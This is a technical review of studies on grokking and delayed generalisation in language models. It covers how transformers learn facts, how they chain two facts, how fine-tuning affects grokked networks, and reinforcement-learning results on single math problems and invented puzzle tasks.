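Most facts don't follow from a rule. Knowing where one person was born doesn't help a model predict where anyone else was born. The most it can do to generalise is recall the fact when the question is worded differently.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tested this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They invented a population of people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and generated short biographies from sentence templates, keeping some templates for each person out of training. They trained a model with 44 million weights, not counting embeddings, on biographies that never repeated, and measured how well it predicted the attributes in the withheld templates.

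Learning had three phases. The model soon learned how common each attribute was across the population. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level achievable from these frequencies without information about individuals. For example, if 200 birthplaces were equally common, the loss on the birthplace would be ln(200), or about 5.3. The model began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

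To predict a birthplace, the model has to attend to the person's name, and this attention grew during the plateau, while the loss stayed flat. Zucchet and colleagues took attention patterns from various checkpoints of one model and had a new model use them throughout its training. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model learned the facts without a plateau. This shows that the first model plateaued because it lacked these attention patterns.

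The order of events is the same as in modular addition. The result also resembles the experiments in which ready-made embeddings removed the delay, though here the attention patterns were ready-made instead. But an addition network answers all its training sums correctly during the delay, whereas on Zucchet and colleagues' account the plateau is a period of slow learning, with no earlier stage of successful memorisation. They argue that until the attention forms, the model's errors barely reach the name tokens, which would make facts slow to learn even in familiar wordings. Comparing the model's recall in familiar and unused wordings during the plateau would test this directly.

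They mention grokking only as speculation. Before the right attention has formed, a network can still make slow progress on a task in a way that probably generalises badly. Grokking might occur when the network learns this shortcut first and later loses it because of regularisation.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others, because the model formed the necessary attention patterns sooner and could then use them for everyone. Too much imbalance made the plateau longer again. Real text is also uneven, with some people mentioned constantly and most hardly at all. A language model might therefore form these attention patterns early, from text about famous people, and already have them when it trains on text about obscure ones.

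*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) does describe late factual recall in larger models as grokking. This group, which is not the one that studied OLMoE, examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. At first the models' predictions increasingly matched those of a simple program that looks up which token usually follows the preceding ones in the training text. As this match levelled off, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly.

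Li, Agrawal and colleagues call the match a measure of memorisation, but it concerns common word sequences and doesn't show that the models had stored the facts behind the questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose throughout training, so the timing also depends on the test. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues likewise found that Pythia's answers to different prompts changed abruptly at different points in training. Both results support the idea that large models acquire abilities in stages, but they don't establish that a model first fitted examples of an ability and generalised from them later.

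### Do the numbers from arithmetic carry over?

In their survey, Barez and colleagues make the same distinction. They discuss the BERT and biography experiments as similar findings from outside grokking settings. They describe grokking itself as "almost exclusively seen in closed-domain settings", but they acknowledge that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour.

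They also warn that no current study has shown that the quantitative conclusions from grokking experiments transfer directly to large-scale pre-training, where the dataset size, weight decay and number of epochs are different. Those conclusions would include the critical data size and the finding that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay. Because the warning is about missing evidence, it leaves open whether a language model could grok under some conditions.

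Muckatira and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for when a skill generalises and then change the mixture of training text. But Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later abilities is retrospective, so it doesn't yet show that developers could spot such a change during a training run.

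## Can a pre-trained model still grok a new task?

If pre-training suppresses grokking by supplying good representations, delayed generalization should return when a new task needs something that pre-training didn't supply. Combining two stored facts is a good candidate for such a task. A language model may correctly complete "Barack's wife is" and "Michelle was born in", yet fail on "Barack's wife was born in" unless it writes out the intermediate step. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) note in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that earlier studies found this gap in a range of language models, and that it did not shrink as the models got larger.

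One study trained small transformers from scratch to test whether they can learn the skill at all. Its results give a baseline for how long the delay is without pre-training.

### Learning to combine two facts

The researchers invented 2,000 entities and gave each of them 20 random facts, such as who its wife is, for a total of 40,000 basic facts. Two basic facts can form a chain:

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⇒ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

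In the example, h is Barack, r₁ is "wife", b is Michelle, r₂ is "born in" and t is 1964. The middle entity b is called the bridge, and the conclusion is an inferred fact.

The network trained on all 40,000 basic facts and on some of the inferred facts that follow from 38,000 of them. None of the inferred facts in training relied on the other 2,000. The researchers could therefore test the network separately on unseen combinations of the 38,000 facts and on combinations of the other 2,000.

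In one run, the training set had about 274,000 inferred facts, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 basic facts. The eight-layer network got over 99% of its training facts right by about step 14,000, but until then its accuracy on unseen combinations of the basic facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy came close to 100% after around 50 times as many steps, or roughly 700,000. The run passes all three tests for grokking, because the unseen combinations were randomly selected from the same pool as the training ones. By the end, the network had gone through its training set about 1,100 times.

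Combinations of the reserved facts were a different matter. The network still got none of them right after 2 million steps.

### Why the ratio of inferred to basic facts matters

Each basic fact leads to an entity with about 19 unreserved facts of its own, so there are at most about 19 inferred facts for every basic one. A ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of the possible combinations, and the highest ratio tested, 18, covers about 95%. At 18, the network got 96.7% of unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting its training facts, so generalization was not delayed. The same happens in modular addition when a network trains on most of the table.

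Wang, Yue and colleagues kept the ratio at 9 and enlarged the dataset by raising the number of entities from 2,000 to 10,000. The gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, stayed the same. They conclude that grokking depends on how the data is distributed, not on reaching a critical amount of data.

They explain this with the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, in which training eventually favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. A network that memorises has to store every basic and inferred fact separately. One that chains facts needs at most two copies of each basic fact, for reasons explained below. With 2,000 entities, the numbers are:

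| Inferred facts per basic fact | Facts to store when memorising | Facts to store when chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 176,800 | 80,000 at most |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 80,000 at most |
| 18 | 724,000 | 80,000 at most |

With five times as many entities, both columns would be five times as large, so the advantage of chaining would stay the same. Modular addition is different because its general rule needs no more storage as the number of sums grows.

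This suggests that a larger corpus would remove the delay for two-step questions only if it included more combinations of facts about the same people, not just facts about more people. Ordinary text rarely includes such combinations for anyone who isn't famous, which might be one reason why larger language models still have the gap.

### Two copies of each fact

To see how the network chained facts, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into the token it most resembles. They also tested which vectors affected the answer. They ran the network on a question, ran it again with one token changed so that the answer was different, and copied a single internal vector from the second run into the first. If this changed the first run's answer, the vector had helped determine it.

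After grokking, the lower layers retrieved the first fact and encoded the bridge entity in a fifth-layer vector. The upper layers combined the bridge with the second relation to retrieve the second fact. The bridge was already present when the network finished fitting its training facts, but it barely affected the answer at that point. Its influence grew as the network generalised, so the delay was mostly the time the network took to learn the second retrieval.

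Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact stored in the lower layers before they can look it up. Training pushes the network to store that copy only if the fact appears as the second step of some training example. The reserved facts never appeared in that position, which explains why the network could not combine them however long it trained.

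Comparisons don't have this problem. To decide which of two people is younger, a network can look up both ages in its lower layers and compare them in higher ones, so it doesn't need a second copy of either fact. Networks also learned comparison only by grokking, but afterward they could compare people whose ages had appeared only as basic facts.

The first version of *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* suggests that this might explain why existing language models show substantial evidence of the first step of such reasoning but not of the second. If so, a pre-trained model would need more than good representations of words to combine new facts. It would also have to store those facts again in its upper layers, which could take as long as it does in a small network.

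*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* reports that a fully grokked transformer was nearly perfect on a difficult reasoning task on which GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Pro did badly. But the two commercial models were given the facts in the prompt or through retrieval, whereas the small transformer had trained on them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a pre-trained model would grok the task after similar training.

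### Real facts and larger networks

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, instead of the invented facts used in earlier experiments. They augmented the data to raise the ratio of inferred to basic facts, then trained until accuracy on new combinations jumped, or for at most about 300,000 steps. They used a weight decay of 1, ten times the value in the experiments with invented facts.

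However, they trained their model, an eight-layer transformer of the same size as the one above, from scratch. Like the instruction-tuning experiment of Zhu and colleagues, the study therefore doesn't test whether pre-training prevents late generalisation. Abramov and colleagues also report only the best of three runs, though they say results varied by only one or two percentage points between runs.

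Size alone doesn't seem to prevent grokking. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer, as deep as some language models, on arithmetic modulo 97. It had memorised its training examples by about step 1,000, and the researchers place the change to generalisation around step 10,000. Like small networks, it had to learn its number representations. The embeddings of its vocabulary of only 99 symbols were disordered early in training and later formed a circle.

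### Teaching new facts to a network that has grokked

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the situation of a pre-trained model by first training networks to combine facts, then fine-tuning them on new facts. They used a transformer whose layers share weights, so it can look up a second fact in the same place as the first. The initial training data again had 2,000 entities and 40,000 basic facts, 2,000 of which appeared only on their own.

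This network did learn to combine the reserved facts, but only late in training. It had fitted its training data by about step 100,000. By about step 300,000, its middle layers consistently contained the right bridge entity for questions about reserved facts, but its answers became reliable only after step 1,000,000. Part of the delay may reflect the difficulty of these questions, which are harder than a random sample of combinations because no combined question in training had used the reserved facts.

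The researchers then added training questions that paired each reserved fact with an ordinary one, with the reserved fact as the first step in some questions and the second in others. By step 300,000, whenever the network correctly answered a question about reserved facts, it had identified the bridge as an intermediate step. As in the experiments above, long training was unnecessary given enough varied data.

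When He and colleagues added only questions with the reserved fact as the second step, accuracy on unseen questions still rose late, but the middle layers did not contain the right bridge. They call this "fake" grokking. It counts as grokking by the definition used here, which depends only on accuracy, but these networks behaved differently in fine-tuning from networks that did contain the right bridge.

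The fine-tuning data contained 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts, and every combined question answerable from the old facts, but no combined questions about the new ones.

| Unseen question | Network that finds the bridge | Network with "fake" grokking |
|---|---|---|
| New fact first, old fact second | Often right as soon as it has the bridge | Does not learn to combine them |
| Old fact first, new fact second | Finds the bridge but not the answer | Does not learn to combine them |

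Even the better network needed either another period of grokking or much more fine-tuning data to answer reliably when the new fact came second. Earlier training removed the delay only for the step it had prepared the network for, which matches the prediction about pre-training quite well. The failure at the second step is puzzling, because shared layers should have made the new fact available there too.

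However, the initial training used artificial facts rather than language. He and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to ordinary transformers, whose layers don't share weights.

### What a test with a language model would need

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models' reasoning kept improving with repeated fine-tuning, but that alone doesn't show that the models failed on comparable problems when they first fitted their training solutions.

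Two-step questions would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could invent entities that appear in no pre-training text, fine-tune a language model on facts about them with a ratio of about 7, and hold out some of the combinations. They could then repeat this with a copy of the model that starts from random weights. If pre-training suppresses grokking, the pre-trained copy should have a shorter delay or none. If the delay comes from storing facts a second time, it might be about as long in both copies.

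The compute required would be manageable. The original experiment used 512 examples per step for about 700,000 steps. At ten tokens per example, that is about 3.6 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what OLMoE trained on.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Some reports of late improvement in pre-trained models come from reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on only one mathematics problem. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, has about 1.5 billion weights and had already been trained on a lot of mathematics.

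One of their problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model wrote 1,024 answers to it at each training step. Before step 100, the model was already getting it right almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for well over 1,000 steps. The researchers call this "post-saturation generalization". They tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and checked how often it put its final answer in the required box.

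| Step | MATH500 accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 96.6% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94.2% |

Nearly 90% of the total gain came in the first 60 steps. This means the model was not failing on unseen problems when it fitted the training problem, so the result doesn't pass the second test for grokking. The later gain, from 69.8% to 74.0%, was 21 more problems out of 500.

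Much of the early gain came from learning to format answers correctly. When the researchers rewarded the model only for using the right format, MATH500 accuracy still reached about 65%. The base model also often repeated itself at the end of a response, which could prevent it from giving a final answer. Format is unlikely to explain the later gain, because the share of correctly formatted answers had already levelled off. Accuracy also rose, from 70.6% at step 60 to 74.6% at step 1,860, when a second language model judged the answers regardless of whether they were boxed.

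A geometry problem gave a larger late gain, with average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rising 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. The average never exceeded 35.7% in that run, so it was at most 25.8% at step 500. This upper limit is above the untrained model's 17.6% but below the 29.2% that the format reward achieved with the sail problem, so some of the late gain could come from learning the format late. The researchers measured the gain from step 500, but the model had fitted the problem before step 100, so the full change after fitting may be different.

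### Why the scores kept rising

Wang, Yang and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking because weight decay made almost no difference. MATH500 accuracy reached 71.8% with the basic reinforcement learning loss alone and 71.4% with weight decay added. This is useful evidence about the cause, but it doesn't settle whether the result is grokking, since networks can grok without weight decay. The high accuracy on unseen problems at step 60 is a better reason to say the result is not grokking.

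The late gain depended on keeping the model's answers varied. The training method compares eight answers at a time and gives each one a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If all eight answers are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one is wrong, it gets a score of about −2.6 and each of the others gets about +0.4. The researchers added a loss term that encourages varied answers. This caused occasional mistakes, which kept training going. Without that term, the model improved little after about step 150.

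Near the end of training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem became a mix of correct working and meaningless text in several languages, while its answers to other problems stayed readable. The researchers describe this as overfitting. It began only after about 1,400 steps, whereas in grokking, overfitting comes before generalisation.

The late improvement also did not occur in every model or set-up. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse within 200 steps in almost every set-up, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B declined after about 100 steps when trained on a single problem. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on 1,209 problems, its test scores began to fall before it had fitted the training set.

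### A late jump on puzzles the model could not solve

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that a pre-trained model failed completely. They adapted a puzzle game called Manufactoria, in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented. In one family of 742 training puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about 4 billion weights, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

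Training that rewarded only programs that passed every check failed, because the model never produced one. The researchers therefore started with about 100 steps of partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of checks it passed, and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For around 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every check, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

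Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it doesn't meet the first criterion, that the model fits its training data before it generalizes. The curves in their further examples plot success on the training puzzles, which the model failed throughout the plateau.

Slow exploration can explain the plateau and the jump. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. With an all-or-nothing reward, it can learn from a puzzle only if some of its programs pass and others fail. If every program has the same chance of passing, the number of useful puzzles is:

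| Chance that a program passes | Useful puzzles per step |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 (one every 13 steps) |
| 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 39 |

At first the model has almost nothing to learn from. Each improvement then gives it more useful puzzles, which makes the next improvement faster. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers saved successful programs and reused them in later steps. The jump came earlier, though the model then took longer to reach its final level.

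The pattern also appeared with a model of 14 billion weights and on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. On that task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's success rate on its training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. After training, it solved 70–85% of new problems of the same difficulty, so there is no sign that it fitted the training problems without generalising. Its success rate fell below 10% on the hard problems and stayed near zero when the balls moved in unusual, perfectly repeating patterns.

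Some of these results bear on what earlier training has to supply. Instead of giving partial credit, the researchers tried training the model on easier puzzles first. After some basic puzzles, it practised either matching colour patterns or treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two kinds of practice were about equally difficult, but only pattern matching led the model to master the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns. Similarly, in the experiments with ready-made embeddings, a representation helped only if it suited the task.

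On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit slightly raised the share of checks passed, then stopped helping. The model never wrote a program that passed every check, so it had no complete solution to learn from.
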